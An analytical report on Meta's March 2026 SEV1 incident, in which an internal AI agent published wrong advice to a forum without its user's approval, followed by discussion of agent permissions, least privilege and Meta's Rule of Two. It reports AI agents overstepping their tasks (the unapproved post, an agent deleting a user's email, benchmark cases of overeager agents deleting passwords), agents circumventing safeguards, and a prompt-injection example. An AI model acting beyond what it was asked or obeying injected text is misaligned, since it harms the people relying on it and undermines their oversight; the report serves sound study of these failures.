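# Meta's SEV1 incident of March 2026: an AI agent's forum post without human sign-off

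## What happened at Meta in March 2026

In March 2026 an AI agent at Meta posted technical advice on an internal discussion forum without the approval of the engineer using it. The advice was wrong. An employee followed it, and for nearly two hours Meta staff could reach company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the event SEV1, the second-highest level on its internal severity scale. The Information, a technology news outlet, first reported the incident on 18 March. Meta confirmed it and said that "no user data was mishandled".

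An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A tool call is a request by the model to do something outside itself, such as reading a thread or publishing a reply. A chatbot with no tools can only return text to its user, but the same model with a posting tool can publish text to a whole forum before the user has read it.

The agent was an in-house tool for Meta's staff. Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, described it in The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) as "similar in nature to OpenClaw within a secure development environment". OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that acts through its user's accounts and files; it can, for example, sort and delete the user's email. Clayton did not say that Meta's agent ran OpenClaw's code, or explain what "secure development environment" meant. The phrase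 usually refers to a setting isolated from live systems, but the agent could still reach the forum.

Lower numbers mean worse incidents, so SEV1 is presumably the second-highest level, below SEV0. The press reports do not give Meta's criteria. ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off-Script*, an article for legal-technology professionals, describes SEV1 as the level for incidents that need an immediate all-hands response, but cites no source. The rating most likely reflects the exposure of data, since a mistaken forum post that nobody acted on would probably not have been rated so severely.

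### From question to exposure

One employee (the asking employee) posted a technical question on the forum, and another (the requesting engineer) put that question to the agent.

The incident began when someone posted a question, which TechCrunch called "a standard action". An engineer then used the agent to analyse the question. As far as anyone has reported, the engineer asked only for analysis. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* adds that the engineer had not directed the agent to post.

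After completing the analysis, the agent posted a response to the original question, with advice on the technical issue. The Information, citing internal Meta communications, reported that it did so "without approval". According to The Verge, only the engineer who had requested the reply should have seen it. The post was labeled as AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, and Clayton mentioned a disclaimer in the footer.

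Someone then followed the agent's advice. TechCrunch and Engadget both identify this person as the employee who had asked the question, who in TechCrunch's words "ended up taking actions based on the agent's guidance". The reports don't say what those actions were, which is the largest gap in the account. Engadget describes a "domino effect" that gave some engineers access to systems they should not have been able to see, and The Decoder describes a chain reaction. Both phrases suggest at least one further step between the employee's actions and the exposure, but neither outlet names the step, the system or the setting. TechCrunch calls the amount of data "massive" but gives no figure.

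The access lasted nearly two hours, and The Verge reports that Meta has since resolved the issue. It is not publicly known how Meta noticed the exposure or what it did to end it. Engadget, summarizing The Information's report, cites a source who said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made the data public during the exposure. Engadget commented that this might be dumb luck.

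The two hours cover only the exposure. Nobody has reported how long the advice was on the forum before the employee followed it. A colleague could have caught the error during that time.

### Who reported what

Nearly all public information about the incident comes from one article, Jyoti Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, in The Information. It is based on internal Meta communications, an incident report and a spokesperson's confirmation. TechCrunch, Engadget and The Decoder retell the story and credit the article, but they are still useful for particular details. TechCrunch and Engadget state explicitly that the employee who asked the question acted on the advice, and The Decoder mentions the label. Engadget also reports that Meta's internal report referred to unspecified "additional issues" behind the breach.

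The Verge added Clayton's statement to the earlier reporting. The statement is the fullest that Meta has given, and it includes the comparison to OpenClaw and an account of what the agent did and did not do. The Guardian covered the incident on 20 March. Meta told the newspaper the same thing about user data, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*.

The evidence comes from one set of internal documents, described by a single outlet, and from a company spokesperson. Agreement among many articles on the sequence of events is therefore not independent confirmation. The two sources are fairly consistent with each other. Clayton disputed who was to blame, saying the employee should have known better or checked, but did not dispute the reported order of events.

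### Where the accounts disagree

The date is the easiest to settle. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, gives 18 March 2026 as the day of the incident. So does the entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026). But The Information, writing on 18 March, placed the episode "last week", and the Verge article attached to Incident 1471 has the same two words in its first sentence. Since 18 March was a Wednesday, the exposure probably fell in the week that began on Monday 9 March. The databases appear to have recorded the date of publication. (The OECD entry, whose summary is itself AI-generated, also calls the agent "Meta's OpenClaw", which turns Clayton's comparison into an identity.)

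Reports differ slightly on how long the exposure lasted. ITPro, citing The Information, says "over two hours". The Verge says "almost" two hours and The Decoder "nearly" two, while TechCrunch rounds to two. "Nearly two hours" is better supported, though the difference is unimportant.

A more important difference between the accounts is how many people were involved. In ComplexDiscovery's account, a single engineer posts the question and then asks the agent about it. INCIBE's *AI incident at Meta drives improvements in the security and control* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also describes one engineer, who consults the agent and receives bad instructions. The Information clearly describes one person posting the question and another consulting the agent. If one person had done both, the unapproved post would have made no difference to the outcome, since the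 engineer would have received the same advice in private. With two people, the missing approval is part of the causal chain because the post is the only reported way the advice reached the employee who needed it.

Clayton said that the employee dealing with the agent was "fully aware" of talking to a bot, citing the disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply on the thread. Clayton did not specify which employee this was, or whether the reply came before or after the damage. It was probably the employee who asked the question, since the requesting engineer had started the agent and needed no footer to know what it was.

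The most consequential disagreement is about what the agent itself did. SentiSense's aggregator entry, *Meta Experiences Large Sensitive Data Leak Due to AI Agent Error* (2026), says the agent "autonomously exposed" data and "bypassed" identity and access management, the software that controls which employee may open what. But the entry also mentions an engineer whose trust in the agent's advice inadvertently led to the breach, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent exposed the data autonomously. ComplexDiscovery's account doesn't mention the person who followed the advice, and says the content of the post somehow opened the data to any engineer who came across it. Clayton, by contrast, told The Verge that "the agent took no action aside from providing a response to a question."

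Meta has an obvious interest in that answer, but the early reporting supports it. TechCrunch and Engadget, both working from The Information's article, report that a person acted between the post and the exposure. The Information's article drew on internal Meta documents as well as the company's press office. Its first sentence has the agent "taking action without approval that led to the exposure" of data, which is easy to misread as saying the agent exposed the data itself. On the available evidence, the agent wrote and published a post, and a person then took the action that exposed the data.

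Clayton's phrase "no action aside from providing a response" does not distinguish between answering the engineer and publishing on the forum. The engineer had asked for an answer, but the agent also posted one on the forum.

The accounts also differ on what staff could see. The Information refers to sensitive company and user data. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) describes it as internal data about employees and users. ComplexDiscovery and SentiSense both list proprietary code, business strategies and user-related datasets. ComplexDiscovery attributes this list to The Information, via TechCrunch and others, but TechCrunch's article mentions only "company and user-related data". The longer list is best treated as unconfirmed.

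Meta said that "no user data was mishandled." That statement is about what employees did with the data, so it is consistent with the report that user data was available to people who should not have had access to it.

Finally, the sources differ on the "additional issues" involved in the incident. Engadget writes that they appear in Meta's internal report and that they led to the breach. Privacy Guides writes that other security issues contributed to the severity of the incident, and attributes this to an employee who spoke to The Information. On Engadget's reading, the bad advice was one of several causes and the exposure might not have happened without the others, whereas on Privacy Guides' reading the other issues may only have made the incident worse. A finding like this would normally appear in an incident report, which favours Engadget's attribution but doesn't show which wording is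 closer to the finding itself.

### What Meta has said since

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of Meta changing its internal agents because of the incident. Meta's last reported statement specifically about the incident seems to date from March 2026. On 25 March, *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reported that Meta said the data had not leaked outside the company and that it had contained the issue.

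INCIBE's notice, however, refers to improvements in its title and states that Meta has strengthened its security controls. It quotes no announcement and lists only press reports as sources. The specific measures it gives are "possible actions": better validation of AI-generated answers, narrower automated permissions and more human oversight of critical tasks. These are sensible guesses about what a company would do. ComplexDiscovery has trouble with the sequence of events but is more careful about the remedies, noting that Meta had disclosed no specific remediation steps or policy changes.

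In October 2025, Meta published *Agents Rule of Two*, a blog post that presents a security framework for AI agents. Meta says the framework "deterministically" reduces the severity of security risks when developers follow it. Meta has not said whether the in-house agent had to follow it.

In June, Meta had a separate internal data exposure, which WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* describes. That data came from software that tracked workers' laptops. In August, Reuters published *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), an investigation of Meta's plan to reorganise its workforce around agents. A Ukrainian summary of it, InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), cites internal documents in which agents had begun to carry out large-scale destructive actions that a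 human would be unlikely to take. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks had risen by 40%, and the time staff spent fixing such problems by 70%. These figures suggest that the March incident was not a one-off, but they do not separate incidents caused by agents from the rest, so they cannot show how common this particular failure was.

Meta continued to deploy agents after the incident. In September it began a broad rollout of a new agent to its employees, according to ClawBeat's *Meta Pushes Its New AI Agent on Employees* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report. The summary covers incentives for using the agent but does not mention approval before posting.

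Meta's most recent remarks on agent safety concern Muse, a consumer agent it launched the same month. In November, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) described more than two dozen internal posts about undesired behaviour by Muse, including messages with bank balances that did not belong to the recipient. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real or invented. Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse could reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Meta also told TechCrunch that employees test different versions of Muse from the public's, according to *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* (Сизов, 2026). In these remarks, Meta did not discuss the March forum post or the agent behind it.

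### What is not public

The gaps in the record limit what anyone outside Meta can conclude about safeguards, and some of them matter more than others.

- The agent's name and the model inside it. Without these, outsiders cannot test the same system or find out whether it had behaved this way before.
- The wording of the request. "Analyse this question" and "help me answer this question" invite different behaviour. The Verge notes that it is not clear whether the engineer planned to post the answer publicly at some point.
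- Whether any rule or software setting required a person's approval before the agent could post.
- The advice itself. Nobody outside can judge how wrong it was, or whether a competent engineer would have noticed.
- The "additional issues" in the internal report, which may include weaknesses in the systems that held the data.

The third of these gaps is the easiest to overlook, because the phrase "without approval" can suggest that the agent got past a confirmation gate, a point in the software where an action waits until a person approves it. The phrase establishes only that the engineer never approved the post. There may have been a gate that failed. Or the agent may have been told to ask first, either by the engineer or in a standing instruction, with nothing in the software to enforce this. It may also be that nobody had set any requirement, and the agent simply used the posting tool it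 had.

All of the published facts, including The Verge's statement that the reply was for the engineer alone, fit each of these possibilities. Summer Yue, the Meta alignment director whose OpenClaw agent deleted her email in February, had told the agent to confirm before acting, but no such instruction is on record for the forum post. ComplexDiscovery asks how the agent "bypassed intended delivery controls", but nobody has yet shown that such controls existed.

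## How a request for analysis can become a published post

Meta has not published how its agent works. Meta's spokesperson called it similar to OpenClaw, whose developers document how their program turns a message into actions and a reply. Meta's agent may differ at any step, but any agent that can read a thread and post to it needs some version of this process.

### One run of an agent

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to analyse a colleague's forum question. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* divides what follows into receiving the message, assembling context, running the model, executing tools, streaming the reply, and saving the record.

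The context is all the text that the model receives, and the engineer's request is usually a small part of it. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the software adds general instructions, guidance on the available tools, and several files that the user can edit. One of these files, AGENTS.md, holds instructions that apply to every task. The general instructions include an "Execution Bias" section, which directs the model to act on a request at once and continue until the task is done or something blocks it.

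The model uses this context to produce text, a tool call, or both. To read the question, it writes a call that names a tool and gives details such as which thread to fetch. The software checks the call's format, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and passes everything back to the model. The model may then call other tools, for example to search internal documentation. The loop usually ends when the model answers without calling another tool. In OpenClaw, a confirmed final reply to the original conversation also ends it.

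Publishing a reply can be a tool call like any other in this cycle. The format check would catch a call with a missing detail, but it doesn't test whether the engineer wanted a post. Developers can add a check for that, since OpenClaw lets extra code block a tool call before it runs. Without such a check, a well-formed call to a permitted tool goes through.

### Reading from and sending to a channel

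OpenClaw can work inside Slack, Microsoft Teams, Discord and similar services. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, the agent by default answers in a group only when an approved member mentions it. The software also adds the thread's history and any quoted messages to the agent's context, including text from people who aren't allowed to trigger it. In OpenClaw's Slack connection, a single group of message actions covers both reading and sending, and it is on by default. An agent set up to read a question in Slack can therefore normally answer it there too.

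The answer can reach the group in two ways. With automatic delivery, the software posts the model's final text without the model having to call a posting tool. With tool-only delivery, the final text stays private, and the model must call a message tool to make anything visible in the group.

Automatic delivery is the current default. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Groups* gave tool-only delivery as the default and called automatic delivery "legacy", so the developers have apparently changed the default at least twice. Neither version is dated, so it is unclear which default applied in March 2026.

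If a group uses tool-only delivery and a policy makes the message tool unavailable, OpenClaw falls back to automatic delivery so that the reply is not lost. An administrator who removed the tool to stop the agent from posting could therefore cause its replies to be posted automatically, although OpenClaw's diagnostic command warns about the mismatch.

Where the analysis appears also depends on where the engineer asks for it. If the engineer mentions the agent in the forum thread, automatic delivery puts the analysis in that thread for everyone to read. If the engineer asks in a private chat, the final text comes back to that chat, and the agent has to make a separate call to post on the forum. Nobody has reported which the Meta engineer did.

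### Meta's workplace agents

Meta's staff had several agents at the time. Four days after the first report of the incident, *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent to Help Lead Meta* (Ticong, 2026) described two of them, drawing on The Wall Street Journal. My Claw can use an employee's chat logs and work files, and can contact colleagues or their agents on the employee's behalf. Second Brain, built at Meta on Anthropic's Claude, indexes project documents and answers queries about them. It was introduced to staff as "meant to be like an AI chief of staff". Employees' personal agents also had an internal group in which they communicated with each other.

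The following day, The Next Web's *Meta’s CEO is developing a personal AI assistant to handle executive duties* (2026) described both tools in much the same way, also based on the Journal's reporting.

No source identifies either tool as the agent in the incident. My Claw could be the agent, given its name and its ability to send messages for its user, but Ticong discusses the incident in the same article without connecting it to either tool, and Meta may well have had other agents that resembled OpenClaw. The two articles do establish that Meta was giving employees agents that could write to other people, so users sometimes wanted their agent to message a colleague.

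### Four routes to a public reply

An agent of this kind could have gone from "analyse this" to a public reply in four ways:

- the model took answering the question to be part of the task;
- the software sent the model's output to the thread by default;
- an instruction not to post was missing or lost;
- the model knew that posting exceeded its task and posted anyway.

These explanations can overlap. Based on the published facts, the most likely one is that the model treated answering as part of the task, but automatic delivery is hard to rule out.

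### Answering as part of the task

Once the agent has fetched the thread, its context contains both the engineer's request for analysis and the colleague's forum question, which is itself a request for an answer. The model has to interpret both. It could reasonably read "analyse this question" as the first step in answering it, especially if it has general instructions to continue until the task is done.

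Standing instructions may not settle whether an agent should ask before posting. The current version of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* permits anything the user asked for, including posts on the user's behalf, and requires the agent to ask first before "public or outbound actions the user did not request". Whether the agent must ask therefore depends on whether the user's words amount to a request for a post. An earlier version was stricter, requiring the agent to ask before any public post and before "anything that leaves the machine". But it also encouraged the agent to respond in group chats when someone asked it a question or when it could "add genuine value". Answering a technical question it has just analysed seems to fit that guidance.

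The best evidence for this route would be a log in which the model finishes its analysis and then makes a separate call to post, perhaps telling the engineer that it has answered the colleague. The reporting somewhat supports this sequence. The Information places the post after the analysis, and The Verge writes that the agent "also independently publicly replied", which sounds like a second act. But these are the reporters' words and may not match the log.

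### Automatic delivery to the thread

Here the model writes an analysis for the engineer, and the software publishes it. The model does not select the audience and may have no information about who will see the text.

Like OpenClaw, Claude replies in public by default when it works in Slack. According to Anthropic's *When Claude responds*, if another bot mentions Claude at the top level of a channel, Claude replies in a thread under that message, unless someone has turned off the channel's automatic responses or the channel is shared with another company.

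A log with a public post but no posting call would show that the tool had delivered the reply automatically, as would the tool's delivery setting. Clayton's statement that the agent only provided a response, read literally, fits automatic delivery well. But The Verge's statement that only the requester should have seen the reply suggests that the tool normally delivered answers privately. If it had posted publicly by default, it would also have exposed many other engineers' answers, and staff would probably have noticed before March. Neither objection applies if a bug or an unusual setting in one thread made the reply public.

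### A missing or lost instruction

Some organisations have a written rule against agents publishing text themselves. The Apache Software Foundation offers its projects a template for AGENTS.md in which one rule begins "Do not publish" and requires the agent to leave its text in a drafts directory for a person to send. It also advises projects to delete any rule they will not enforce.

Meta's agent may have had no such rule to disobey. If it had one, the rule could still have failed to reach the model. By default, OpenClaw cuts any instruction file longer than 12,000 characters, and the model does not see the text that was cut. When the main agent hands work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent receives only two of the instruction files, so it would miss a rule kept in the user's profile. In long conversations, the software condenses older text to make room and can lose an instruction, as happened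 in Summer Yue's case. OpenClaw's developers describe the safety instructions in the prompt as "advisory", and the model may not follow them even when it sees them.

A missing instruction against posting would make the other routes easier, but it cannot explain the post by itself because something still has to lead the agent to post. To establish that the instruction was missing, Meta would have to compare its instruction files with the exact context the model received. The lack of any reported rule against posting fits a rule that was never written better than one that was written but didn't reach the model, though the reports are too brief for this to be more than weak evidence.

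### Knowingly exceeding the task

For this route, the log would have to show that the model recognised a limit and posted anyway. For example, the log might contain reasoning in which the model noted that the engineer had not approved a post, or it might show that the model tried another tool after the software refused its first attempt. Evidence that the model hid the post from the engineer would strengthen the case.

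*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) counts a single action against the user's intentions or company policy as misalignment, and reserves "scheming" for the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The forum post would meet this definition of misalignment if the model chose to publish it against the engineer's intentions. It does not look like scheming, because the agent's reply appeared in an open thread with a notice that an AI had written it. The software may have added that notice, so it is weak evidence about the model, but replying publicly to a named colleague still suggests that the agent was not trying to hide the post.

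Models sometimes break explicit limits. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026 and found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour, including agents that disregarded direct instructions and circumvented safeguards. People post the conversations that alarm them, so the count cannot be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The incidents show that a model can knowingly exceed its limits, but nothing published about the Meta incident suggests that the agent did so.

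### How often agents exceed harmless requests

If models often do more than users ask, that tendency could explain the Meta post. Two months after the incident, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published a benchmark of this behaviour in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They call an action overeager if the prompt did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads data marked as sensitive. Under this definition, an unwanted forum post would be overeager.

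Each test gives an agent a harmless task in a sandbox that also contains opportunities to overstep. In one, the task is to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of some production passwords. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four agents in the paper's illustration deleted the passwords.

The researchers wrote 101 starting scenarios and varied them to produce 500. They checked that scripted "cautious" behaviour would set off fewer alarms in each scenario than scripted "overeager" behaviour. They then ran four coding agents with six models, in 15 combinations and about 7,500 runs. Software recorded the agents' commands and tool calls, and fixed rules decided whether a run had overstepped. Three of the models ran in all four products, with these overeager rates:

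| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenHands asking before it continues, while the other products are more permissive. The products differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of asking. But OpenHands completed slightly more of its tasks than the others, so its low rates of overstepping did not come from doing less work.

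The rates are probably somewhat too high. Two people reviewed 50 of the runs and upheld 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged. They found none that the rules had missed.

The researchers also used the benchmark to test what happens when the prompt leaves out the limits of the task. They ran Claude Code on 76 hand-picked scenarios, with and without a passage setting out what the user had consented to. Removing the passage raised the overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

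Stating the limits had a smaller effect in the full benchmark, where the scenarios also differed in wording, file layout and other respects. GLM-4.6 overstepped 2.6 percentage points less often when the prompt named what was out of scope than when it gave no hint, a difference that could be due to chance. Results in the smaller experiment also varied between runs. With no stated limits, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped 21.1% of the time in the first run and 6.6% in a repeat. A sentence telling Meta's agent not to post might have prevented the post, but these results give no reason to rely on one.

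Unwanted messages were rare. The benchmark has 25 scenarios about overreach in communication, and in a repeat of the full test the rate for these was 4.0% in Claude Code, 2.7% in Codex CLI and zero in the other two products. With so few scenarios, those percentages represent only a handful of runs. The recording software could also miss actions on remote services, such as posting to a forum. The benchmark therefore makes it credible that an agent would exceed a harmless request with no attacker involved, but it provides little evidence of how often an agent asked for analysis will publish it.

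A follow-up benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour on 19.51% of harmless tasks across 20 combinations of agent and model. It adapts its scenarios to draw out the behaviour, so that figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in everyday use either.

### The word "rogue"

The Information called the agent "rogue" in its headline, and most of the coverage repeated the word with different meanings. The Information's first sentence faults the agent for acting without approval, and The Decoder similarly describes an agent "acting on its own". Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* says the agent "went rogue" by giving an engineer incorrect advice. The Verge treats going rogue as a matter of degree, writing that the OpenClaw agent that deleted Yue's email had gone "more directly rogue".

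Some accounts were less committed to the idea that the agent went rogue. Frank Landymore of Futurism opened with a "rogue AI agent" but then described the event as a mix of AI hallucination and "a game of telephone". The AI Incident Database does not use the word "rogue" in its description.

The wrong advice is the weakest reason to call the agent rogue. An agent can be wrong while doing exactly what its user asked, and few people would have called this one rogue if it had given the same advice to the engineer in private.

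Acting without approval is a better reason to call the agent "rogue", but how well the word fits depends on how the analysis came to be posted. If the software posted the output by default, the model only wrote the analysis it had been asked for, and the fault lies with whoever chose or overlooked the setting. If the model treated posting a reply as part of the task, it exceeded the request by misreading it, as a new employee might. "Rogue" suggests something closer to defiance, which fits only if the model knew it was exceeding its task.

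Meta's defence goes too far in the other direction. Clayton told The Verge that a human could also have posted the inaccurate advice but, as The Verge pointed out, a human might have tested it first. "Unapproved" describes the post accurately whichever of the four routes led to it, and implies nothing about what information the model had.

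## Permission to post: accounts, tools and audiences

Whichever route led to the post, the agent needed a credential that the forum recognised, such as a token or key, to publish it. It needed a way to send text, either through a posting tool or through software that delivered its replies automatically. The forum also had to accept posts from that credential in that thread.

Different people usually control these conditions. An administrator or the user issues the credential, the agent's developers choose its tools, and the forum's owners decide who may post. Each can easily assume that someone else has set the limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, warns that a credential or tool connection is "not permission to take every available action". A company therefore needs action permissions, which are software-enforced rules about which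 actions an agent may take, on what and for whom.

Nobody has reported how Meta had configured its agent's credential, tools or access to the forum.

### Whose account the agent uses

An agent can act through its user's account or have its own identity. The choice affects how much the agent can reach, whether anyone can tell afterwards who did what, and how easily an administrator can revoke its access. Clayton compared Meta's agent to OpenClaw, which acts through its user's accounts. It is plausible that Meta's agent did too, but no report establishes whether it did.

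An agent using a person's account can often do whatever that person can. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. One common type of access token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project the user can open. Summarising the open issues in one project needs only two read-only tools. Similarly, engineers can normally post on a forum, so an agent with an engineer's credential can too, even if nobody decided that it should.

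Administrators can give an agent with its own identity less access than its user has, or more. An agent that serves a whole department may need access to whatever anyone there might ask about, so its answer to one person could contain material that another reader should not see. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya et al., 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will read its output. On a forum, people with different permissions share an agent, and according to the paper, no popular protocol supports this.

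Borrowed accounts also make it harder to establish who acted, because services often log an agent's requests exactly as they log the user's own. South and colleagues want a credential that names both the person and the agent. *AI-Auth* (2026), an IETF working draft and not an internet standard, takes a similar approach, in which the user delegates authority to the agent and the audit trail records the user's part. The post at Meta was labelled as AI-written, but a post made by an agent under the engineer's name could have carried the same label.

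An agent is easiest to cut off when it has its own identity, because an administrator can disable that identity without affecting the engineer's account. If the agent works through the engineer's logged-in session, the administrator may have to log the engineer out as well. OpenAI points out that stopping a task doesn't revoke its credential, so a token may still work after the task ends, and that work already under way may continue after someone revokes the credential. A colleague who has already read the agent's advice can still act on it after either step.

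The best arrangement for a forum is probably what South and colleagues call a delegated user sub-identity, in which the agent's identity derives from the user's session but remains distinct from the user. The forum could then accept a post from the engineer and refuse the same post from the engineer's agent. Official guidance in the United States is at an early stage. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the US standards agency NIST, is still taking comments for a possible project on the subject, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

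### Least privilege on a forum

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed least privilege among eight principles for designing secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main benefit, they wrote, is that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". The principle therefore applies to the Meta incident even though nobody attacked the agent.

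Two of their other principles affect how a company should apply it. One is fail-safe defaults, which means that a system blocks every action that no rule permits. If an administrator forgets to list an action as allowed, the agent can't perform it and a user complains. If the administrator instead lists forbidden actions and forgets one, the agent can perform it, and nobody may notice the omission until it does.

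Complete mediation means that the system checks every access. A check on the agent's posting tool would miss text that the agent software delivers automatically, as OpenClaw can. A check in the forum would cover both routes, which fits OpenAI's advice that companies place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. But if the agent and the engineer use the same credential, the forum cannot apply a stricter rule to the agent because it cannot tell them apart.

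Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated permissions with the difference between reading and writing, which is too coarse for a forum because private and public answers are both writes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) breaks least privilege for agents into five questions: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what details the call contains, how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. The details of a call include its recipient, so a permission can allow a tool to send a given text to one person but not to a thread.

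On a forum, this gives at least five permissions:

| Permission | What the agent can do | What can go wrong | Does "analyse" need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Fetch the thread and related documents | The agent may take in material that its readers should not see | Yes |
| Draft | Prepare a reply for the engineer to publish | The engineer may publish it without checking | No |
| Reply to the requester alone | Return its answer to the engineer | The engineer may act on bad advice | Yes |
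| Reply in the thread | Answer the colleague in front of other readers | Someone may act on the advice before the engineer has read it | No |
| Post to everyone | Start a new discussion or notify the whole forum | The advice reaches people who never opened the thread | No |

To analyse the colleague's question, Meta's agent had to read the thread, perhaps search internal documentation, and return its answer to the engineer, for which a private chat window would have been enough. Permission to draft a reply would have saved the engineer some copying if the analysis turned out to be worth sharing. For its advice to reach the asking employee directly, the agent needed permission to reply in the thread, which the task as reported did not require. No report suggests that the agent posted beyond that thread.

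Draft-only access, which lets an agent prepare a message but not publish it, would have prevented the unapproved post. It would not have corrected the advice; the engineer might have spotted the error or published the draft unread. Draft-only access also does not limit what the agent reads. OpenAI notes that if an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, requiring approval before sending does not undo its access to sensitive records.

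*SkillScope* (2026), a study of the add-on instructions and code that extend agents, observes that an action can be legitimate for one task but exceed the permissions needed for another. If the engineer had written "answer this for me", replying in the thread would have been part of the job. A tool can avoid interpreting such wording by starting every task with draft-only access and letting the user grant permission to publish separately.

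The evidence is against leaving the posting tool available and trusting the model to choose a narrower one. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that models tested on ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of the same tendency, did this more often after a temporary failure. On a forum, a model might try a public reply after a private one failed to send.

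### Meta's Rule of Two

The Agents Rule of Two, which Meta had published five months before the incident, addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent reads and then obeys as an instruction. Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse such text, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
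- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties in one session, without starting a new session with a fresh context, the agent should not operate autonomously. At a minimum it needs supervision, through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta explains the limit using the example of an email assistant. A spam message tells the assistant to forward the contents of the user's inbox to the attacker. The attack fails if the assistant doesn't read the spam, can't open the inbox or can't send mail.

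Applying the rule to the forum post requires some assumptions:

| Property | Did Meta's agent have it? | Known or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| [A] Untrustworthy inputs | It read a colleague's question, which Meta may or may not class as untrustworthy | Assumed |
| [B] Sensitive systems or private data | Probably, as an internal engineering tool, but no report describes its access | Assumed |
| [C] Changing state or communicating externally | Yes, since publishing a reply changes the forum | Known |

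The data exposure does not establish [B], because an employee's action caused it and the agent may never have had access to that data.

The result depends mainly on [A]. Meta's closest example is a "High-Velocity Internal Coder", an agent that writes and runs code on a company's internal systems. It has [B] and [C], and its developers remove [A] by filtering what it reads according to who wrote it. If Meta treated employees' posts as trustworthy, the forum agent had at most two of the three properties and could post without supervision. Otherwise, it probably had all three and needed approval or some other check. Even then, it may not have needed approval, because one safe version of the email assistant can write to "trusted recipients" without a person reading the message first, and colleagues on an internal forum could well count as trusted.

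Meta lists agent mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges among the threats for which the rule is not sufficient, and it calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute. The rule can still prevent some harm from ordinary errors, because an agent that lacks [C] cannot publish bad advice, whether the cause is an attacker or a misreading. But the rule gives a developer no reason to remove [C] from an agent that reads only trusted text. Least privilege does, because analysing a question never required a public post, so it is the better guide for this incident.

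### How 21 systems set permissions

Someone still has to decide what each agent may do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems and proposals that let permissions differ from user to user. It divides this work into three stages, which would apply, for example, to an engineer who never wants an agent to post.

*Specification* is how the user expresses the rule. The engineer might write "never post for me", pick "never" from a menu, label data as private or public, fill in a structured rule, or write code. In some systems the user specifies nothing.

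*Derivation* is how the system turns the engineer's choice into the rule it will apply. The system can use the choice exactly as given, translate it by a fixed procedure, or have a model translate it. If the engineer has specified nothing, a model can predict the rule from the request and its context.

*Enforcement* is how the system catches a violation. Ordinary code can check each action against the rule, or a person or a second model can judge it. Some systems have a model write the enforcement code, one leaves enforcement to outside tools, and one relies on the agent to comply.

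A mistake at any stage can let a post through. A model that translates "never post for me" into a rule might cover new discussions but leave out replies. Code that enforced this rule perfectly would still allow a reply in the thread.

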